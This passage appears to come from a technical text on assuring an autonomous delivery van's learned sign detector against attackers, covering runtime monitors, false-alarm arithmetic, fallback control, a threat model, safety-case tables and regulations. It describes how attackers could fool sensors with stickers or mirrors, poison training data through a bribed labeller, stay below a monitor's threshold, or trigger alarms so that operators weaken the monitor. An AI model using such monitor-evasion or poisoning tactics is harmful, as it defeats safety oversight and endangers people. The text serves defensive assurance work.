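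Engineers can train monitors to resist attacks, just as they can train detectors. *RODEO* (2025) reports an average AUROC of 87.4% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 69.3% under a strong attack. The second score is much better than a collapse to zero, but it is too low for a monitor that has to stop a van reliably without stopping it constantly.

### Rare attacks and frequent alarms

Even a monitor with excellent test results can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Let a be the share of seconds under attack, d the probability of an alarm in an attacked second, and f the probability of an alarm in an ordinary one. By Bayes' rule,

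P(attack | alarm) = ad / [ad + (1 − a)f].

Suppose one second in a million is under attack, and the monitor detects 99% of attacked seconds and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the others. In a million seconds, or about 278 hours of driving, it raises about 1,000 false alarms (3.6 an hour) and has one attacked second to detect, so about one alarm in a thousand is real.

Security researchers call the failure to allow for this the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson described it for computer intrusion detection in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that people in the field still do not clearly understand how low a false-alarm rate must be. The share of attacks is also uncertain, and *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) notes that analysts may have to estimate it for unknown attacks.

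To have only one false alarm in 1,000 hours, or 3.6 million seconds, the van needs

f = 1/3,600,000 ≈ 0.00000028.

That is about 3,600 times lower than before. If d stayed at 99%, about 78% of alarms would be real, but a stricter threshold usually lowers d as well.

Published precision does not carry over to the street either, because precision depends on how often attacks occur. If half of the moments in the tests of ISD-SLAM were under attack, a precision of 96% and a recall of 97% would imply a false-alarm rate of about 4%. If the same monitor ran where one moment in a million was under attack, only about one alarm in 40,000 would be real.

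Requiring several alarms in a row reduces false alarms. If false alarms were independent, the probability of one in each of three consecutive seconds would be 0.001³, or about once in 278,000 hours. Glare lasts longer than a second, so the real improvement would be much smaller. The van would also have to wait for the third alarm.

Engineers can measure the fleet's false-alarm rate fairly quickly. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 hours without a false alarm are enough to claim fewer than one per 1,000 hours at 95% confidence, and 100 vans driving eight hours a day would log those hours in under four days. Ordinary driving cannot establish the detection rate, d. To claim that d is at least 99% for one kind of attack, the engineers would have to stage about 300 independent attacks and have every one detected, and the claim would not cover an attacker who changed the method.

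### What the van does after an alarm

Engineers can pair a learned controller with a simpler one they can verify. The learned controller drives while the vehicle is well within safe limits, and a monitor switches to the simpler controller before the vehicle gets too close to those limits. With this arrangement, known as Simplex, engineers don't have to verify the learned controller, but the monitor must switch early enough for the simpler one to recover.

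It also needs trustworthy measurements. The threat analysis showed that an attacker can stop the van or hide an obstacle from it by fooling just one of two sensors. Software cannot remove that weakness, because a real pedestrian hidden from the LiDAR and a false one on the radar produce the same two readings. With q corrupted sensors, a van needs at least 2q + 1 sensors that measure the same thing to be sure of the answer.

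*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves a more general version for learned controllers in mobile-phone networks. If measurements contain no noise, a monitor can guarantee safety against q corrupted channels if and only if, after any 2q channels are removed, the rest still determine the safety-relevant quantity. With too few channels, no monitor can guarantee safety, with or without noise.

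A monitor can tolerate more corrupted channels when some sensors are beyond the attacker's reach. In Al-Eryani's example network, three trusted counters raised the limit from two corrupted channels to six. The van's closest equivalents are its wheel sensors and inertial unit, but they measure only the van's own motion and cannot detect a pedestrian.

The van's fallback should therefore not depend on the suspect sensor. The engineers might choose a graded response, in which the van slows to 20 km/h when the LiDAR and radar disagree about an object near its path. If the disagreement persists, a rule-based controller without machine learning takes over, follows the path already planned, brakes for anything on the radar and stops at the next safe place. A remote operator looks at the images before letting the van continue. If the satellite position disagrees with the inertial estimate, the van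 can treat every junction as if it had a stop sign until the two agree again.

Reverting to version 13 of the detector would be a poor response to a suspected backdoor in version 14, because the older training set may already have contained the poisoned recordings.

Slowing down also helps when the cause is natural. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) calculates a confidence score for the object detector in an automated parking system from conditions such as fog, lighting and speed. A van could use a similar score to choose its speed. The method does not account for attackers, who can wait for a clear day, when the score is high.

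Calling a human for every alarm works only if alarms are rare. With 3.6 false alarms per van per hour, a fleet of 100 vans would make 360 unnecessary calls an hour. At two minutes each, these would keep 12 operators fully occupied, and about 999 out of 1,000 calls would be false alarms. Operators may start dismissing alarms without looking, much as pilots have switched off terrain warnings. At one false alarm per van every 1,000 hours, the fleet would make one unnecessary call every ten hours.

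### Detection delay and braking distance

Let v be the van's speed, t the time the monitor takes to confirm a problem, and b the braking deceleration. With half a second for the software and brakes to respond, the van needs a distance of

v(t + 0.5 s) + v²/(2b)

to stop. The braking distance used earlier, 20 metres at 60 km/h, corresponds to b ≈ 6.9 m/s².

| Speed | Immediate alarm | Alarm after 1 second | Alarm after 3 seconds |
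|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 5.0 m | 10.6 m | 21.7 m |
| 30 km/h | 9.2 m | 17.5 m | 34.2 m |
| 50 km/h | 20.8 m | 34.7 m | 62.5 m |

Suppose an attacker starts hiding a pedestrian from the LiDAR when the van is 20 metres away. At 30 km/h, the van can still stop if the monitor confirms the problem within one second, but not if confirmation takes three. Most of the delay comes from waiting for confirmation to avoid false alarms, and only a small part comes from computing. SMIRK's perception, including its monitor, took at most 52 milliseconds per image, during which the van would travel 43 centimetres.

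In the graded response, the van reacts to the first sign of disagreement by slowing gently to 20 km/h, at 3 m/s², and brakes fully after three seconds. This reduces its total stopping distance from 34 metres to about 24, which is still too far for the pedestrian at 20 metres. In a narrow street where people may appear at that distance, the engineers would have to choose between confirming sooner and driving at about 18 km/h from the start. Confirming sooner seems the better choice if most false alarms cause only a few seconds of slow driving.

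### Attackers who want an alarm

Some attackers may want to set off the monitor. If an alarm makes the van stop, somebody who wants to block deliveries, rob the van or cause a rear-end collision does not need to fool the detector. Al-Eryani found the same problem in networks, where an attacker who can push the system to the monitor's trigger point controls the switch to the fallback, however good the monitor is. Authenticating the measurements does not help, because the disturbance can be real.

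Braking fully at any disagreement could undo the protection that the van gained from its third sensor, because an attacker would again need to fool only one sensor, perhaps with a $60 set of mirrors. The van must therefore respond more mildly to a disagreement than to an obstacle that two sensors confirm. Slowing to 20 km/h still causes a delay, but it is much less useful to an attacker than an emergency stop and less dangerous for the car behind.

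An attacker can also use false alarms to prepare a later attack. After a week of unexplained alarms at one junction, the operator may be tempted to raise the threshold there or switch the monitor off. If the operator retrains the monitor each month on recent recordings, it may learn to treat the attacker's disturbance as normal. Changes to the monitor's threshold or training data should therefore go through the same checks as a new version of the detector.

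The operator can also look for patterns in repeated alarms. At one false alarm per 1,000 hours, three different vans are very unlikely to have independent false alarms at the same corner on the same day. Such a cluster suggests a local cause, perhaps somebody with a mirror or a shop's new glass front. The operator can send vans along another street until someone has inspected the corner.

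## Building and maintaining the certification argument

The van's engineers now have results from ordinary tests and staged attacks, records from runtime monitors, and proofs about limited changes to images. To get approval, they have to connect this evidence to a claim that an authority can accept or reject, and state in advance what would invalidate it.

### One claim and its parts

The top claim might read, "Until 30 June, vans with version 14 of the detector and the listed sensors may deliver by day in this town at up to 30 km/h. Their risk of injuring anyone is acceptable, both when nobody interferes and when any attacker within threat model 3 does."

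Threat model 3 describes an attacker who knows the van's design and braking rule and has €2,000 to spend. The attacker can put one sticker up to ten centimetres wide on a sign, disturb one type of sensor at a time, stage scenes at up to five places a month and bribe one labeller. The attacker cannot change the map, the protected recordings or the training software, but showing this requires a separate argument about conventional computer security.

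The engineers split the top claim into six sub-claims, all of which have to hold.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data: this attacker cannot plant a chosen error through the month's recordings | Origin records, a cap on recordings per place, 60 staged scenes that reviewers all caught, retraining on a deliberately poisoned copy | The reviewers recognised the engineers' style of staging |
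| Model: version 14 reads signs well enough, with or without one sticker | 10,000 ordinary recordings, 300 sticker attacks on a closed track | A pattern that the testers did not try |
| Sensors: this attacker cannot fool two of the three sensor types at once | 300 track runs with one sensor type under attack | A mirror that misleads the LiDAR also disturbs the radar |
| Monitor: it confirms an attack within one second | 300 staged attacks by testers who know its thresholds, 3,000 hours without a false alarm | An attacker who stays just below the threshold |
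| Response: the van slows or stops without creating a worse danger | Braking tests, trials with a car following | An attacker who triggers alarms on purpose |
| Upkeep: the operator notices when any of this stops being true | Drills, a named person for each assumption | That person is on holiday when somebody publishes an attack |

The table contains six statistical results, each with 95% confidence, so the chance that at least one wrongly passes a bad system could be as high as 30%, which a reviewer who reads each row separately could easily miss. To keep the total at 5%, the engineers have to limit each result's chance of error to 0.83%. Because ln 0.0083 ≈ −4.8, the 3/n rule becomes 4.8/n, and showing an attack success rate below 1% takes about 480 safe runs instead of 300.

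### The step that ordinary tests cannot support

Suppose the developer submits only the 10,000 recordings, with this argument:

1. Version 14 read every stop sign in 10,000 representative daytime encounters.
2. Therefore, when nobody interferes, it misreads fewer than three signs in 10,000, at 95% confidence.
3. Therefore, it reads stop signs reliably even when somebody is trying to make it fail.

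Step 3 fails because a vulnerable detector would probably pass the same test. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) lists related errors collected from six safety arguments in ten papers. One is the claim that a drone is safe because it has passed all standard tests, which ignores possible counter-evidence such as failures in real use. Another is the claim that it is safe because its last 100 flights went well.

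The engineers can replace step 3 with a bounded claim: "The van fails to stop in fewer than 1% of attempts when the sign has one sticker on it, up to ten centimetres wide and of a kind our testers tried." The testers should use signs missing from the van's map, because an attacker would choose those.

This claim still leaves the share of attacks, a, unknown. But the engineers can work out how large a may become before the top claim fails. Let R be the overall risk that the authority accepts, p the natural failure rate of the whole van and s the attack success rate. The earlier formula for overall risk then gives

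a ≤ (R − p) / (s − p).

Suppose R is five failures in a million encounters, p is one in a million thanks to the map, and s is at most 1%. The argument then holds as long as attackers interfere with no more than about four in 10,000 encounters. To check this, the operator can have people examine a random sample of recorded encounters for stickers. If they find none in 7,500, the operator can be 95% confident that the share of encounters with stickers was below four in 10,000 during the sampled period.

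If somebody then publishes a pattern that works half the time, the permitted share drops to eight in a million. The sample of 7,500 can no longer show that the van is within the limit, even if nobody in the town has used the pattern yet. The model sub-claim therefore has to lapse when the pattern is published, whether or not there has been a crash.

### What published methods say about attackers

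AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a six-stage method from Paterson and colleagues. Its stages cover the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. Each stage has an argument template that developers complete with their own evidence. If verification exposes a weakness, developers go back to revise the requirements or collect more data.

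AMLAS suits the van's data and model sub-claims well because it covers components trained on labelled examples before release. Its requirements come from a hazard analysis the developers have already done, so the case addresses attackers only if that analysis did. A team whose requirements mention rain, darkness and half-hidden signs could complete all six stages without ever testing the component against an adversarial sticker.

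Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety-case templates at the consultancy Adelard for Dstl. Their top-level argument has three parts: the requirements capture what is needed for safety, the system meets them at deployment, and it will continue to meet them. Separate templates cover requirements, hazard analysis, runtime monitors, learned sensors and later changes, each with a list of likely defeaters.

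The templates cover attackers briefly. Hostile people may be present, and the vehicle should be reasonably resilient against them, but some deployments may need further threat analysis. Developers could build a similar argument for security with different lower-level claims.

One of the templates' patterns is still useful against an adversary. When a test report is used as evidence, the pattern requires separate claims that the report supports the conclusion and that the report is trustworthy. If one dishonest labeller marked both the training and the test images, a high score supports only the first claim.

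Security-informed safety includes attackers in the safety argument from the start. In *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) took an outline safety case for a device such as an infusion pump and asked how each claim would change if somebody wanted to cause harm. The hazards stayed the same, but the likelihood of a hazard leading to an accident might change. They added an explicit threat model, malicious future events and a claim that the device does not help anyone attack it or other systems. They also questioned the evidence, since an attacker might have compromised a tool so that it left out what it found.

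Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish threats that a system's designers planned for from those they ignored or did not know about. The van's designers planned for one sticker but not for two. No test in the table covers two stickers, so the case has to rely on the map, the monitor and a safe response. Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that protections weaken as attackers improve, which may shorten the useful life of equipment. Their example is only an outline, so it cannot show how many attacks the method would catch.

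In a later application, *Impact of security on safety*, Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher examined a research vehicle with learned components. They considered the effects of missing or wrong data between components, including from malicious causes. They assumed an expert attacker, because anybody can buy a vehicle and study it. They recommended checking that the camera feed is live and the picture usable, and identified frequent emergency stops as a hazard. They also found that false speed commands could drive the vehicle into obstacles its LiDAR had detected, an attack that improving the learned detector would not prevent. The analysis was done on paper for a vehicle not built to automotive standards, so it identifies credible attacks but does not measure their success.

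The van's engineers could use AMLAS for the data and the model, and the Adelard templates for the monitor and later changes. They would then apply the security-informed questions to every row of the table, including rows whose evidence seems unrelated to security.

### What reopens the argument

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend reviewing the hazard analysis periodically, after an update to a safety-related component, and when new information about threats or vulnerabilities appears. The van's operator has to turn this advice into rules that staff can follow when they are busy.

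| Trigger | Immediate restriction | Condition for lifting it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody publishes an attack on a similar detector or a listed sensor | The affected claim lapses and the vans follow a fallback rule written in advance | New staged attacks, with the published method adapted to the van |
| Three vans raise alarms at the same corner in one day | All vans avoid the corner | A site inspection and a review of the saved sensor data |
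| A training run produces a new detector | The new version stays off the road | New evidence for data and model, and a check that the monitor still works with it |
| A supplier changes a sensor or its firmware | Vans with the change stay in the depot | New sensor, monitor and response tests |
| The expiry date arrives | Approval ends | A review of every assumption and its evidence |

Suppose the published attack is a pattern placed on stop signs. The fallback rule could be that the vans stop at every junction. If 100 vans each pass 200 stop signs a day, there are 20,000 encounters a day. If people try the pattern in one encounter in 10,000 and it works half the time, one van a day runs a stop sign. A four-week review with no restriction would allow about 28 such failures. If the fallback rule works and takes effect within a day, there would be about one, even if the review takes four weeks.

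The operator should therefore make it easy to restrict the vans and hard to lift a restriction. Any remote operator on duty should be able to impose the fallback rule without asking a manager who is responsible for deliveries. Lifting it should require signatures from both the operator's safety manager and an independent assessor. The authority needs the power to suspend approval in case the operator fails to act. Approval should end automatically if the new evidence is not ready by a set date.

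Engineers need not redo the whole certification argument when they retrain the detector. Braking distance and most of the sensor tests do not depend on the detector's version, provided those tests did not use its output. The tests on the 10,000 recordings, the proofs and the simulated searches can be rerun automatically. Repeating the sticker attacks on the test track is the expensive part. To reduce that cost, the engineers can either argue that version 15 is at least as resistant as version 14, which needs its own evidence, or rely more on protections that do not change each month.

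The map is one such protection. If the vans use only streets surveyed in the past week, an attacker has few unmapped signs to exploit. The engineers can then accept a weaker bound on the detector and shorten the monthly track tests, but they need stronger evidence that nobody can tamper with the map or mislead a van about which street it is in.

### Updating confidence from field data

Some researchers want operation itself to update the argument. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide a component's operating conditions into situations, such as foggy dawns and clear days, and keep a separate estimate for each. With k successes and m failures in one situation, and no prior preference either way, the estimated chance of success and the remaining uncertainty are

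E = (k + 1) / (k + m + 2) and u = 2 / (k + m + 2).

If the system assigns a probability of 80% to one situation and 20% to another, it adds 0.8 of each new result to the first situation's count and 0.2 to the second's. It then weights each situation's estimate by how often that situation occurs.

The team first simulated 5,000 operating cycles in eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day, each with a known failure rate, and the estimates approached those rates. They then tested a modern object detector on street images from BDD100K, a public driving dataset. It found 65.3% of 24,650 people overall, and about 65% on clear days. In fog at dawn or dusk it found only 5 of 22, so E was 25%, and u was 0.083, more than 150 times its value on clear days. An engineer who saw only the overall figure would have no reason to keep the van off the road on a foggy morning.

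Neither experiment included an attacker, and Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not cover unanticipated adversarial conditions. They did examine what happens when the system misjudges the weather. Moving even a small number of clear-day results into the foggy category made the foggy estimate too optimistic, because that category held so little data.

The method also gives old evidence as much weight as new. If a new clothing pattern hid 20 people in a row from this detector on clear days, the estimate would drop only from 65.0% to 64.7%, because 2,758 successes and 1,484 failures are already on record. A van operator who used CUBICS to find poorly tested conditions would still need the separate triggers above to react to an attack.

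*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules for reopening individual claims. Each claim can carry the name of its monitor, a minimum confidence such as 0.95 and an estimate of the resources needed to produce new evidence. The claim reopens if an assumption fails or confidence falls below the minimum. After a change to the system, engineers sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then choose a new proof, a simulation or a manual review for each claim that needs rechecking.

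So far the team has built only the part that engineers use before deployment. Their case study modelled a robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. A safety controller slows the robot when the radiation passes one threshold and halts it at a higher one. One verification tool proved that the modelled controller always reacts predictably and always has a possible next step. Another calculated quantities such as the probability of completing the mission. Whenever an engineer saves a change to the properties for the second tool, a plug-in reruns the analysis and rewrites that part of the assurance case. Engineers must still link the first tool's results by hand.

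The case study had no adversary, and the team leaves learned components to future work. The rules it verified could even help an attacker, because a false reading above the higher threshold would halt the robot until somebody fetched it, as the controller's specification requires. For the van, automatic updates could stop an assurance case from citing results for version 14 after version 15 has replaced it. An engineer would still have to decide whether the new results are relevant to the attacks in the threat model.

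### What authorities ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is the legal text that deals most directly with these attacks. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to threats including data poisoning and adversarial examples. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate.

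Even then, Article 15 will not apply directly to the van's type approval, because the Act largely leaves vehicles and aircraft to their own approval laws. The Act obliges the European Commission to take requirements such as Article 15 into account when it writes new rules under those laws. A developer who cites compliance with Article 15 as evidence for the van would be relying on a duty that the authority does not enforce for vehicles.

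UN Regulation 155 covers vans in countries that apply it. A manufacturer needs approval for each vehicle type and a certificate for its cybersecurity management, which lasts at most three years. At least once a year, it has to report on new attacks and confirm that its protections still work. The authority may withdraw the certificate if the report or the response is inadequate. These rules make something like the triggers above legally binding. The regulation's list of threats includes false satellite-navigation messages, but it sets no maximum attack success rate, so the manufacturer and the authority have to judge what is good enough. The duties fall on the manufacturer, but the van's operator runs the monthly retraining, so the two would need to agree who reports a poisoned training set.

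Manufacturers who follow ISO/SAE 21434 to comply with the regulation also have to write a cybersecurity case, which is much like the argument in the table. The standard excludes the back-end servers (see the threat analysis), so that case could omit the data sub-claim. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including the assurance argument and measures during operation. Its scope lists inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware faults as causes of unsafe behaviour, so a developer can use it for the van's natural failure rate but needs another source for analysing attacks.

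*PAS 11281* (2018), a code of practice from BSI, the British standards body, connects the two subjects. It covers how security affects safety in connected vehicles, with clauses on maintaining defences and managing incidents, and an annex on safety cases. It only gives recommendations, so an authority that wanted to hold the van's operator to them would have to make them a condition of approval.

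Aviation authorities are moving more slowly and setting narrower limits. A joint committee of two standards organisations, SAE International and EUROCAE, is writing guidelines for learned components in aircraft and air traffic control. According to their presentation of the seventh draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition will cover only models that are trained on labelled data and do not change in use. It will go no higher than the middle of aviation's five levels of rigour, which excludes the functions whose failure would be most dangerous, and it will not cover information security.

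The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and aimed to publish the document in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December. A separate report on information security was also a draft with the same target date. A developer who fully followed the current draft would still have to use other rules to build an argument that the component withstands an attacker.

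EASA is also developing its own guidance. The second issue of its concept paper on AI covers applications at the first two of its levels, the lower of which is for AI that enhances what people can do. EASA then invited comments, due by 12 August 2026, on a proposed third issue. It links this work to a formal rulemaking task and to the SAE and EUROCAE committee, so the texts may still change together.

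The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends assurance cases, adversarial testing, runtime assurance and testing after acceptance, among other methods. That list matches the van's needs better than the aviation draft does. But the guidebook is for military systems, is not a directive and does not assign responsibilities. The van's developer could use its methods but would still need someone with the legal power to stop the vans.

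### Fixed or continuous approval

The presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified, or incorrect and not qualified. This is the strictest form of fixed approval. Its advantages are that the developer signs for one configuration, investigators can rerun that exact version after an accident, and attackers have no later updates to poison.

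Continuous approval makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a failure. The operator chooses the recordings, another company labels them, a contractor may train the detector, and the authority watches some of the results. After a crash, each can blame another. The operator also runs the monitors whose alarms might restrict its deliveries, so it has a financial reason to explain those alarms away.

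Frequent updates also create more opportunities for error. Suppose, for illustration, that each new version has an independent 5% chance of containing a serious fault that review misses. Over 12 monthly versions, the chance that at least one has such a fault is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. An attacker could exploit such a fault even if the next version fixed it a month later.

Approving a fixed configuration helps investigators, but it also gives attackers a target that doesn't change. If somebody defeats version 14 in March, the same method still works in December, while the certificate from January remains formally valid. The van would also become out of date as the town changed its signs.

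For the van, the authority could approve a fixed version for a limited time, provided the recorded assumptions remain true. A new attack could therefore end the approval on any day. The authority could also agree in advance to a narrow class of updates, such as new training data from reviewed places with no change to the sensors, the network's design or the monitor's thresholds. Each update would still need its own evidence and signature, so that one signatory is responsible for each version. Any wider change would require a new application.

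Such a scheme will sometimes delay a repair. If version 15 fixes a weakness to stickers but needs three weeks of tests, the vans have to stop at every junction until the tests are finished. That is better than releasing an untested repair, which can easily stop one attack and leave its variants working, as happened with the Go programs.

Restrictions may also discourage the operator from looking for attacks, because every discovery slows its deliveries. The authority can counter this by paying independent testers to attack the vans, requiring the operator to report what its own staff find, and treating a late report more severely than the weakness itself.
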